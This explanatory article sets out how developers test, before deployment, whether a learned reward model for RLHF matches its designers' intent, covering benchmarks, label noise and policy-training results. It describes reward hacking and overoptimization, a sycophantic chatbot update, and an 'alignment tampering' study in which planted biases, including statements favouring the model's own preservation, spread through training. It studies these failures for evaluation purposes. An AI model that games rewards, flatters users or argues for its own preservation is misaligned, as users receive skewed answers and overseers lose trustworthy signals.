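# Evidence that a learned reward model matches what its designers intended, before deployment

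## Reward models and the claim that has to be shown

A reward model is a trained neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. Developers train another AI system, usually a language model, to produce answers that score highly, or they use the scores to choose among several of its answers. This second system is called the policy. Before release, someone has to decide whether the scores follow the designers' intent, meaning what they want rewarded, closely enough to rely on. No one can settle this by inspecting the network, which may have billions of parameters and outputs a single number.

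The practice comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives rewards and shifts toward the actions that earned more. In a simple task the designer can write the reward by hand. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated walker that gains points for surviving and moving forward and loses points for effort. A reward for language is hard to write this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A reader may well prefer one of the poems, but there is no formula for computing which one.

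Researchers tried using formulas as rewards. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how early text generators were rewarded for sharing words with a reference text, and training produced disfluent strings that scored well. Getting a high score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure is called reward hacking. The alternative was to learn the goal from human judgments, an approach that began with games and robotics in 2017 and became widely known through ChatGPT.

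### From comparisons to a score

Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. They sample two or more answers to each prompt and ask people, or often now another language model, to compare them. Each comparison gives a preference pair, which is two answers to one prompt with a label marking the better one. The reward model for InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose training method ChatGPT followed, was trained on about 33,000 prompts, and labelers ranked four to nine answers to each. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

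To make the reward model, the developers take a copy of the instruction-following model and attach a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They then need a rule that connects such numbers to people's choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Write r(x, A) for the score of answer A to prompt x. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

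P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores give a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the labels in the data as probable as it can. This is equivalent to minimizing the total penalty, which is −log P for each pair, where P is the predicted probability of the answer that the labeler chose. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

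*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) states that the formula assumes every answer has a fixed utility for its prompt, and that an annotator drawn at random from the population chooses an answer with probability proportional to its utility. Each answer therefore gets a single score, even when labelers want different things.

A developer can also skip the fitting and prompt a language model to act as a judge, using its grades as the reward. The judge is given a rubric, a written list of criteria for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its hard rules include that the answer contain exactly five artifacts and that each come from a different culture and period. Clear organization is a softer principle. A rubric states part of the designers' intent in writing, so colleagues can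 dispute it. The developer still needs the same kind of evidence as for a fitted reward model to show that the judge applies the criteria as the designers meant them.

### From a score to a trained policy

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-N sampling, which changes no weights. The developer draws N answers to a prompt from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This still shifts the distribution of answers. The usual measure of the shift is KL divergence, which describes how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats, and is zero when the two are identical. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound for best-of-N of log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16.

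Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring answers more likely, over many rounds. Without a brake, the process can end in repeated text or nonsense that happens to score well. Developers therefore freeze a copy of the starting model, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. They look for the policy π that maximizes

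E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where y is an answer that π writes to prompt x, E stands for the average over prompts and answers, and π₀ is the reference policy. In words: earn as much reward as possible, minus a price for every nat of distance from the starting point. The number β sets the price.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the exact solution to this objective in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Because of the exponential, small differences in score can cause large changes in probability. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, trained policies with β = 0.05. At that setting, a score advantage of 0.69, which is only a two-to-one preference under the Bradley–Terry formula, multiplies an answer's odds by about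 a million. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, but they move toward it, so a modest scoring error can make an answer common even if the reference policy would almost never write it.

Rafailov and colleagues also rearranged the equation so that developers can train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The ratio between the new policy's probabilities and the reference policy's still defines an implicit reward, so developers still need to ask whether that reward matches what they intended.

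### What comparisons leave open

Preference data do not determine a single reward. Suppose we add to any reward model's scores an amount that depends only on the prompt, such as 5 points for every answer to one question and minus 2 for every answer to another. The two answers in a pair share a prompt, so the amount cancels when we subtract one score from the other, and the predicted preference does not change. *UBP2* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning from preferences, therefore aims to recover only one of a class of rewards that produce identical comparisons.

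This particular freedom is harmless in training. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards which differ only by a prompt-dependent amount have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective, because the rescaling step cancels the difference. Best-of-N is also safe, since it compares answers to one prompt at a time. But the scores can't be reliably compared across prompts. An answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another, so the comparisons provide no basis for a fixed pass mark. Eisenstein and colleagues had the same problem when taking the median score of several reward models, and had to add a training term that pulls the scores in each pair toward zero.

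Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with infinite data, and that this matters only if those functions would lead to different outcomes in the use at hand. Shifting the reward by an amount that depends only on the prompt doesn't change the outcome of training, but gaps in the data can leave room for reward functions that do.

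Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the labelers compared only A with B. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the labels as well as scores of 2, 1 and 9. Best-of-N over all three answers returns A with the first set of scores and C with the second, and more comparisons of A with B would not show which set is right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that comparisons underdetermine scores outside the coverage of the data. With language, nearly all possible answers are missing from the comparisons, as C is here.

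Real networks do differ in this way. For each of several tasks, Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models at each of three sizes on the same data, varying only the random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out preference pairs, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. Some of these disagreements may be harmless, since several of the 16 answers may be about equally good. But the top picks of one reward model also scored markedly lower with reward models from other pretraining runs, so part of their high score came from the quirks of one network. The networks had at most 3 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, though the gap did not disappear at the larger sizes tested.

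### Four links between intent and behavior

The claim that a reward model matches its designers' intent is better treated as four claims, because each can fail while the others hold, and a test that supports one may be irrelevant to another.

The labels may not express what the designers want. Lambert points out that a labeler's preferences can shift over a long run of comparisons, while the fitting treats each comparison as independent. Gehrmann adds that some judgments, such as when to refuse a request, depend on the application and the organization's policies, so one company's labels may be wrong for another's product. In April 2025, an update left OpenAI's GPT-4o so sycophantic that it praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Lambert notes that preference data can reinforce such behavior when they give more weight to being supportive than to being accurate. A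 reward model that reproduced such labels perfectly would pass every test against more labels of the same kind.

*Labels to scores on new answers.* Even if the labels are sound, a reward model may score new answers of the same kind incorrectly. InstructGPT's developers saw a mild form of this problem. Pairs of answers to the same prompt were so similar that scattering them through the training data made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted its training examples at the expense of new ones. A reward model can also learn to reward a spurious feature, such as length, that tends to accompany the better answer in the training pairs but isn't part of what the designers intended.

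Once training begins, the reward model has to score whatever the changing policy writes, and optimization steers the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains from training carry over to the true reward, the score an answer would get if someone applied the designers' intent perfectly, provided the learned reward is close to the true one on average over the starting model's answers. But nobody observes the true reward. That average also gives almost no weight to rare answers that training's exponential weighting can make a million times more likely, so the average error has to be tiny to rule out large errors on them. If the average error is larger, the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

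A good reward model does not guarantee a good policy. Reinforcement learning searches imperfectly over a finite set of prompts, and the result depends on the starting policy. Malik and colleagues found that reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve a policy when the reward model and the policy were derived from different instruction-tuned models. A poor reward model can also do no visible damage if a high KL coefficient β keeps the policy close to a good reference policy. Good behavior in the policy is therefore weak evidence about the reward model, whose flaws may appear when a developer reuses it with a lower β or a longer run.

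### Two decisions

A developer with a finished reward model has to decide whether to train a policy on it and, later, whether to release that policy. People often treat these as one decision, but they need different evidence.

No trained policy exists when designers decide whether to train one with the reward model. The evidence has to come from the reward model's scores on labeled pairs and on answers edited or searched for to expose errors, and from tests that approximate training with little compute, such as best-of-N. Wrongly approving the reward model wastes a training run, but it need not do much more harm if someone examines the result.

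By the time of the release decision, evaluators can read the policy's answers and judge directly whether they match what the designers intended. Evidence about the reward model then matters less, but it is still useful because evaluators see only a sample of the answers, and the reward model's known errors can help them decide what else to check. Malik and colleagues conclude that benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good reinforcement learning. On that view, a bad benchmark result is reason enough to stop before training, but justifying a release takes more evidence than a good result.

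Best-of-N products are an exception to this division. In these products, the reward model ships with the policy and selects every answer users see, so approving the reward model for use is already a release decision.

The tests in the following sections bear on different links:

| Test | Link it examines |
|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out human judgments | Labels to scores on fresh answers |
| Comparing that agreement with results after training | Ordinary to optimized answers; reward to behavior |
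| Distance between a learned and an intended reward | Intent to labels and labels to scores together, where the intended reward is known |
| Controlled edits for known biases | Labels to scores on fresh answers; intent to labels, if the labelers share the bias |
| Search for bad answers with high scores | Ordinary to optimized answers |
| Inspection of the reward model's internals | Labels to scores on fresh answers |
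| Runs with increasing optimization | Ordinary to optimized answers |
| Check that a corrected bias has not moved elsewhere | Ordinary to optimized answers; reward to behavior |

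## Measuring agreement with held-out human judgments

The easiest way for developers to get evidence about a reward model is to set aside some labeled comparisons before training and test the model on them afterwards. The model scores the answers in each comparison, and its ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the answer that the labelers chose gets the highest score. The calculation is quick (Malik and colleagues need about eight minutes to run their benchmark on a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters), but the resulting percentage is hard to interpret.

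### Running the test

Developers should hold out whole prompts, along with every answer to them and any close paraphrases. Each ranking of answers yields many pairs, and if developers split these pairs randomly between training and test data, most test prompts will also appear in the training data, often with the same answers. The reward model can then score well by memorizing which answers people preferred.

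Designers should also hold out some labelers. A labeler who likes bulleted lists will tend to favor them in both the training and test pairs, so a reward model that learned her preference scores higher on her test pairs. If accuracy drops on labelers who contributed no training data, part of the score came from learning the habits of particular people.

Test results also depend on which language models wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts, using reward models built on three model families. Each group of reward models ranked text from its own family somewhat higher than the other groups did. If one language model wrote most of the right answers in a test set, reward models built on that model have an advantage.

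Developers then check for contamination, meaning test material that has leaked into the training data, by searching their preference data for the test prompts and near copies of the answers. This is laborious with large public collections. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained their reward models on 26 million preference pairs selected from a pool with more than 40 public sources. The test prompts may also have been in the underlying language model's pretraining data, which an outside developer usually can't inspect. Newly written, unpublished prompts carry the least risk of contamination.

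Evaluators score a fitted reward model by comparing the numbers it assigns to the answers. When a language model acts as the judge instead, the order of the answers can affect its judgment, so evaluators shuffle them. Judges that grade on a ten-point scale also produce many ties. Malik and colleagues award half a point when the right answer ties with one other for the top grade.

An accuracy figure needs an interval around it. For an accuracy a on n independent comparisons, the usual 95% interval is

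a ± 1.96 · √(a(1 − a)/n)

If the pairs are independent, an accuracy of 74% on 1,000 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 points either way. But pairs that share a prompt are not independent. Ranking nine answers to one prompt produces 36 pairs, so about 28 prompts are enough to produce 1,000 pairs. If the reward model tended to get all of a prompt's pairs right or all of them wrong, the interval would be closer to 16 points either way. Evaluators can estimate the interval by resampling whole prompts and recomputing the accuracy each time.

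Designers should also report results for each domain separately, because an average can hide a large drop in one domain. *VERA* (2026), a paper on adapting language-model judges, reports that after further training on general preference data, its 14-billion-parameter judges fell from 81.1% to 57.3% on safety questions, while their average over six domains rose slightly, from 67.1% to 67.4%.

### RewardBench 2

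Most published comparisons of reward models use a shared benchmark. *RewardBench*, released in 2024, was the first to become standard. It tests whether reward models pick the better of two answers in chat, reasoning and safety. It soon stopped separating good reward models from better ones. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that a rise from about 80% to above 90% on RewardBench did not consistently come with higher scores on other benchmarks. Of the top 20 models, 16 were derived, directly or indirectly, from the same base model or had very similar training data.

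Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be a harder test with newer prompts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The team started with around 3,000 prompts, checked them for overlap with twenty common evaluations, and kept 1,865 in six domains. Outside the Ties domain, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct answer highest. Random guessing earns 25%, compared with 50% when there are two answers. The format is also harder for good models. If a reward model scored the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would pick the correct answer only 73% of the time.

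The table gives scores for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the best reward model in the benchmark's published results, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model from 2025 used as a judge. The intervals come from the formula above.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer correct | Skywork-Reward-V2 (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models both find it accurate | 84.6 ± 3.2 | 75.5 |
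| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 ± 7.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | It matches the majority result, and a person has checked it | 77.6 ± 6.0 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | It refuses or complies as a written rubric requires | 96.7 ± 1.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the question asked, not an altered version | 98.4 ± 1.1 | 80.5 |
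| Ties | 102 | Any of several answers will do | 81.2 | 81.1 |

In Ties, the reward model should score every valid answer to a prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" above every invalid one, with a wider gap between valid and invalid answers than among the valid ones. Suppose it gives red 5, green 3 and brown 2.5. The order is right, but green beats brown by only 0.5, while red beats green by 2. A policy trained on those scores would gain more by switching from green to red, which are both valid, than by switching from brown to green.

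Nearly every entry is weakest at precise instruction following. QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model that averages 76.7%, scores 37.2% in this domain. Strength in one domain is also a poor predictor of strength in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Skywork's model by 12 points in math and trails it by 18 in focus. The overall score is an unweighted average of the six domains, so each of the 160 instruction-following prompts counts about three times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts. A developer whose product rarely has to obey odd formatting rules should weight the domains differently.

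The top score has moved little since. In a comparison from June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% for a Qwen judge that follows a written evaluation procedure and consults rubrics and tools, against 84.1% for Skywork's model. The same judge reached 86.0% with extra evidence prepared for each question. A six-domain average is uncertain by roughly 2 points either way, so evaluators would have to compare the systems question by question to say which is better. Published scores also don't all cover the same questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 500 RewardBench 2 questions to develop its judging instructions and reports accuracy on the others, leaving out the Ties domain.

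The benchmark also mostly measures correctness, which is narrower than human preference, because Malik and colleagues chose questions with a defensible right answer. Where the right answer depends on policy, they had to choose a policy. In a sample safety question, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the answer labeled correct is a refusal. A company could reasonably want its assistant to explain the risks and then help, and a reward model that matched that intent would get this question wrong. Malik and colleagues did remove several disputed categories of request, but Gehrmann doubts that general benchmarks are much use at all for reward models that encode one organization's policies. The developer of such a model needs its own labels, though it can use the benchmark's methods.

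### The noise ceiling

Those labels will contain mistakes, and mistakes limit the accuracy that even a perfect reward model can reach. Let q be the share of pairs on which the reward model agrees with the designers' intent, and let e be the share on which the label is wrong. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reward model agrees with the label whenever both are right or both are wrong:

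a = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

Suppose labels match intent 80% of the time. A perfect reward model then scores 80%, because it disagrees with the label on every mislabeled pair. A reward model that matches intent 90% of the time scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, where the second term counts pairs on which the model and the labelers happen to make the same error. The two models differ by 10 percentage points in how often they match intent, but by only 6 in measured accuracy.

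Rearranging the formula turns a measured accuracy into an estimate of the match with intent:

q = (a − e)/(1 − 2e)

The division magnifies uncertainty. With 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error grows from 2.7 points around the 74% score to about 4.5 points around the 90% estimate. An error in e can shift the estimate further. A score of 74% means that the reward model matches intent on 84% of pairs if 15% of the labels are wrong, but on 98% if 25% are wrong. Collecting more pairs doesn't correct an error in e, so the developer has to find out how often the labels are wrong.

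One way to estimate the accuracy a perfect reward model would score against single human labels is to have two people label the same pairs. If each is wrong independently with probability e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of about 63% for Anthropic-HH, a widely used set of preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. That would put e near 0.245, so a perfect model would score about 75.5%. A score of 80% against labels of this quality would be a warning sign that the model was trained on the test data or has learned errors that the labelers share.

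Taking the majority vote of several labelers on each test pair raises the highest agreement an accurate reward model can reach. If each labeler is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority vote is right about 90% of the time with three labelers and about 94% with five. Relabeling a few hundred test pairs this way is often more useful than adding thousands of pairs with one label each.

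The ceiling also explains why scores from different tests can't be compared. Liu and colleagues report that one of their reward models, built on Qwen3-8B, scored 93.7% on the first RewardBench, 78.2% on RewardBench 2 and 70.6% on a set of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. The 70.6% could be close to the highest possible score against individual votes. By contrast, Skywork's 66.3% on precise instruction following is a real weakness, because a program decided which answers obeyed the constraint and its labels contain few errors.

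### When labelers make the same mistake

This arithmetic assumes that labelers' errors are independent. Suppose instead that in one pair out of five the worse answer flatters the user, and labelers always choose it. Labels still match intent 80% of the time, as before, but the errors now follow a rule that a reward model trained on the same people's labels can learn. A model that learns it would score 100% on the test set while matching intent on only 80% of pairs. A model that matched intent perfectly would score 80%. A developer who chose between them by ranking accuracy would pick the worse one, and a larger test set would only increase the developer's confidence in that choice.

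Flattery is a realistic example, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update suggests. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) lists sycophancy and verbosity among the behaviors models have learned because those behaviors earn high reward.

High agreement between labelers doesn't rule out errors they share. If two labelers both fall for flattery, they agree with each other perfectly, and the calculation in the last section would put their error rate at zero. Using held-out labelers doesn't help either if they come from the same pool and share the weakness. The developer needs a judgment that is unlikely to contain the same mistake, such as one from a program that checks the answer or a specialist with time to look things up.

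Language models are poorly suited to this independent check because they tend to resemble one another. When Gehrmann had models judge whether a summary was faithful to its source article, two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while agreement between human raters was 73%. Both models still did worse than an older, smaller model trained on human labels for that task. In a smaller example from safety, human annotators identified ten harmful responses that an automated safety judge had confidently passed. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught one of the ten, the same one. Ten cases can't establish a rate, but a developer who treated those two models as independent reviewers would have missed the other nine.

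### Whether the labels express intent

People often disagree about a pair because they want different things, although so far we have assumed that each pair has one right label which people sometimes miss. Wang and colleagues examined data in which several people had judged the same answers. In HelpSteer2, where annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 4, the ratings of a single answer differed by at least two points in 43% of cases, and 24% of answers received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, where annotators compare two answers, each answer was preferred by at least one person in 46% of pairs. People disagreed much less about harmlessness, with complete agreement on 87% of examples.

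Small random errors around a common standard do not easily explain those figures. If 70% of users want a short answer and 30% want a long one, a reward model with no information about the user can match at most 70% of their choices, even though nobody has made an error. Its designers then have to decide whose preference counts, and if they don't, the fitting procedure determines it. Wang and colleagues cite a result that Bradley–Terry training on such mixed data amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how many comparisons they win. The rule ignores how strongly people hold their preferences, so an answer that 60 users slightly prefer beats one that the other 40 badly need.

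A developer can at least find out which pairs are contested and report accuracy on them separately. Wang and colleagues built a reward model that gives each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single number, and the distribution splits into separate clusters more often where human raters disagree. The model's accuracy was 81% on all the helpfulness comparisons, and 88% when it could skip the 30% where its scores were least certain. It can't skip uncertain cases when it is used to train a policy, because every answer the policy writes needs a reward.

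*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested individual taste. It used 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each accompanied by the user's earlier questions and a list of what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covered the list and another that avoided it. Human raters gave both answers high marks for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but on the user's own criteria the answers that covered the list averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

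The best score in any of the three domains was 75.9%, by Gemini 3 Flash. Skywork's model, which did very well on RewardBench 2, scored between 67% and 72%. The reward models normally had no information about the user, so they could only predict what people in general would like. Ma and colleagues attribute the better-than-chance scores to overlap between personal and general preferences. Differences in general quality may also partly explain the scores. The rejected answers received lower marks for helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the preferred answers), so a reward model could sometimes find the preferred answer by scoring general quality.

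Ma and colleagues found that adding the user's history made reward models' judgments worse; ordinary reward models have not learned to use it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of the limits of a single shared score than of the quality of any particular reward model. If a product should adapt to its users, its developers need a reward model that takes information about the user as input, and test labels from the same users.

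### Experts, crowd workers and research proposals

Labels can also fail to reflect the designers' intent because the labeler couldn't tell which answer was better. A crowd worker comparing two medical explanations or two programs may have little to judge by except how confident and tidy they look. To try to prevent this, Liu and colleagues required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to have code run before judging it, though the annotators still made the final decision.

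A developer can estimate e by asking specialists to relabel a random sample of the test pairs and measuring how often they overturn the crowd's labels. This estimate doesn't depend on crowd workers agreeing with one another. Relabeling can also reveal systematic errors. If specialists mostly overturn labels that favored the longer answer, the errors are systematic and the noise-ceiling formula no longer applies.

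Even specialists' judgments give a weak signal on some subjects. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked language models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the interval around 60% runs from about 50% to 70%, so the best model's result is barely distinguishable from chance.

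On this evidence, the language model judge's scores would be a poor guide to which proposals experts value if a developer used them as the reward for training a research assistant. To show otherwise, the developer would need many more pairs, with several experts judging each, because the human figure of 77% suggests that a single expert's label is unreliable.

### When accurate labels teach the wrong lesson

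Even if every label is right, the reward model can learn the wrong reasons for them, and the language model that wrote the answers can be the cause. Hahm and colleagues call this alignment tampering. The answers in a preference pair usually come from the policy that developers are about to train, and the label records only which answer won, not why. If the policy's better answers also have some unwanted feature, labelers who care only about quality will keep choosing answers with that feature.

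To demonstrate this, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write two kinds of answers when a prompt contained the words "can you". One kind was helpful and safe and repeatedly mentioned AI, whether or not it was relevant. The other was unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention AI. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. GPT-4.1 ranked each set of four for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair.

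In 41.2% of the pairs, the winning answer mentioned AI and the losing one didn't. The reverse happened in 0.12%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1, the judge, chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, so it wasn't favoring the word itself. Human judgments showed the same pattern. When twenty crowd workers chose the best and worst answers for about 1,000 prompts, the best answer mentioned AI and the worst didn't in 36.1% of cases, and the reverse happened in 1.3%.

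The reward model trained on these pairs learned to favor answers that mentioned AI. Given two answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning against this reward model raised the share of the policy's answers that mentioned AI from 19% to nearly 100%, and best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%. Sampling also amplified more worrying features that Hahm and colleagues planted in the same way, including promotion of particular brands, sexist propaganda and statements in favor of the model's own preservation.

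An ordinary held-out test would not have caught this. Among pairs in which only one answer mentioned AI, the rule "choose the one that mentions AI" agrees with the label 99.7% of the time. New pairs from the same policy contain the same correlation, so a reward model that had learned the rule would score very well on them. Fresh prompts and fresh annotators would not help, and neither would better labels, because the labels are already correct. The test set needs answers from other language models, in which mentioning AI does not predict quality.

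Even a reward model with no preference for an unwanted feature may select answers that contain it. Hahm and colleagues tested four reward models from other developers, all of which preferred answers without "AI" when the content was similar. When used for best-of-N, all four still selected more answers that mentioned "AI" as N grew, because those were the policy's better answers. Measuring the reward model alone would not reveal this problem, since it comes from the policy's answers. Three reward-modeling methods designed to resist reward hacking did not solve it either. Under reinforcement learning, two of them slowed the spread of the word but lost much of the improvement in quality, and with the third, the word spread to every answer.

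Hahm and colleagues deliberately built a strong link, and they say it is an open question how often one occurs naturally. But even a weak or uncommon link can increase the bias. When answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the rest, best-of-16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. When the answers were equally good, the share did not increase. In another experiment, the bias grew when pairs of the harmful kind made up only 5% of otherwise ordinary preference data.

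## Whether agreement predicts the behavior of the trained model

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, worth 10, 2, 1 and 0 under the designers' intent. One reward model ranks them correctly except that it swaps the bottom two, and another swaps only the top two. Four answers make six pairs, and each reward model gets five of them right, so both have a ranking accuracy of 83%. But if best-of-4 sampling draws these four answers and returns the one the reward model ranks highest, it returns the answer worth 10 under the first reward model and the answer worth 2 under the second.

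The second error does more harm as optimization increases. An answer picked at random is worth 3.25 on average. If we draw two of the four answers and keep the one that the second reward model scores higher, the average rises to 4.5. With three answers it falls to 4, and with all four it falls to 2, which is worse than picking at random. Under the first reward model, the average rises with each additional answer, from 3.25 to 5.67, 8 and 10.

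Ranking accuracy counts every pair of answers equally, but optimization depends mostly on which answers score highest. Several teams have tested how much this matters by training a policy on each of many reward models and comparing the results.

### Training a policy on each reward model

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model took a turn as the gold reward model, a stand-in for the true reward, with the other nine treated as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, the team measured ranking accuracy on *RewardBench*, then optimized a policy against the copy and divided its gain in gold score by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly.

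The rank correlation between accuracy and this share of the possible gain was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which the team ran without a KL penalty. Reward models of similar accuracy still led to quite different policies. Accuracy predicted PPO results best when the test pairs set a high-ranked answer against a middling one, while pairs of middling and poor answers were more informative for best-of-N, which optimizes less. These reward models were artificial, though, and labels reversed at random don't produce the systematic biases that real labelers do. The 90 pairings also reuse the same ten networks, so they are far from 90 independent observations.

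In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a policy with each of nine popular reward models and had people compare the results. The starting policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the team paired its top-ranked answer to each prompt with a lower-ranked one, then trained the starting policy on these pairs by direct preference optimization, with the top-ranked answer as the winner. For six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the nine trained policies with one another and with three unmodified models, casting 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

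The best policy earned an Arena score of 1216 and the worst 1172, a gap at which the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the starting model's 1178, though within the margin of error. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model chose correct answers more often than the 7-billion-parameter one (63% against 60%), but the policy trained with it scored 1173, while the policy trained with the smaller model scored 1204.

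Frick and colleagues compared these results with a large set of candidate measurements, which they released as a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations. Plain ranking accuracy on 16,038 earlier Arena votes predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest prompt categories instead of its average, perhaps because training can exploit a weakness in any one category. Scores on the first *RewardBench* correlated negatively with the results.

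This is the best evidence that accuracy predicts what people will think of the policy, but nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and choosing the best of many measurements after seeing the outcome biases the estimate upward. The most predictive test also used votes from the same website where the policies were finally judged. Ma and colleagues report a similar advantage for their benchmark of individual taste, which predicted both best-of-N and PPO results better than earlier personalization benchmarks did when the outcome was how well answers met the users' own criteria. A test is therefore likely to be most predictive when its labelers and prompts resemble the people who will judge the product and the prompts they will use.

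Malik and colleagues compared 113 reward models, more than anyone else. One language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests of skills such as math, coding and factual recall, and each reward model chose among them. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the quality of its choices.

For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before PPO. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 brought it to about the same level, near the 60.3 that direct preference optimization had reached with the same preference data. The benchmark predicted the policy's score only among poor reward models, and only roughly. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline.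 Their results therefore show that decent reward models can bring a policy to a similar peak, but not how the policies would have fared with more training.

### When the reward model and the policy come from different models

Some high-scoring reward models fell well short of that plateau because Malik and colleagues had built them on Llama 3.1 Instruct, while the policy was a Tulu model. Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 share the Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training, so even a shared family is not enough to prevent this. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts came from a different collection than the PPO prompts. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap, and other benchmarks also failed to reveal it.

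A leaderboard can't show this mismatch because it gives each reward model one score for all policies. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a top reward model's data and settings to train their own reward model, starting from the model they plan to optimize.

Reward models also differ in their susceptibility to reward hacking in ways that benchmark scores don't measure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes the training of a family of reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes. Training with the 7-billion-parameter reward model made the policy's answers longer and longer, while answer lengths stayed much more stable with the 72-billion-parameter one. Reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably produce better policies.

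### Judges that write out their reasons

Language-model judges that reason before giving a verdict now do very well on benchmarks, but they can provide poor rewards for training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two such judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The team used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but while the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

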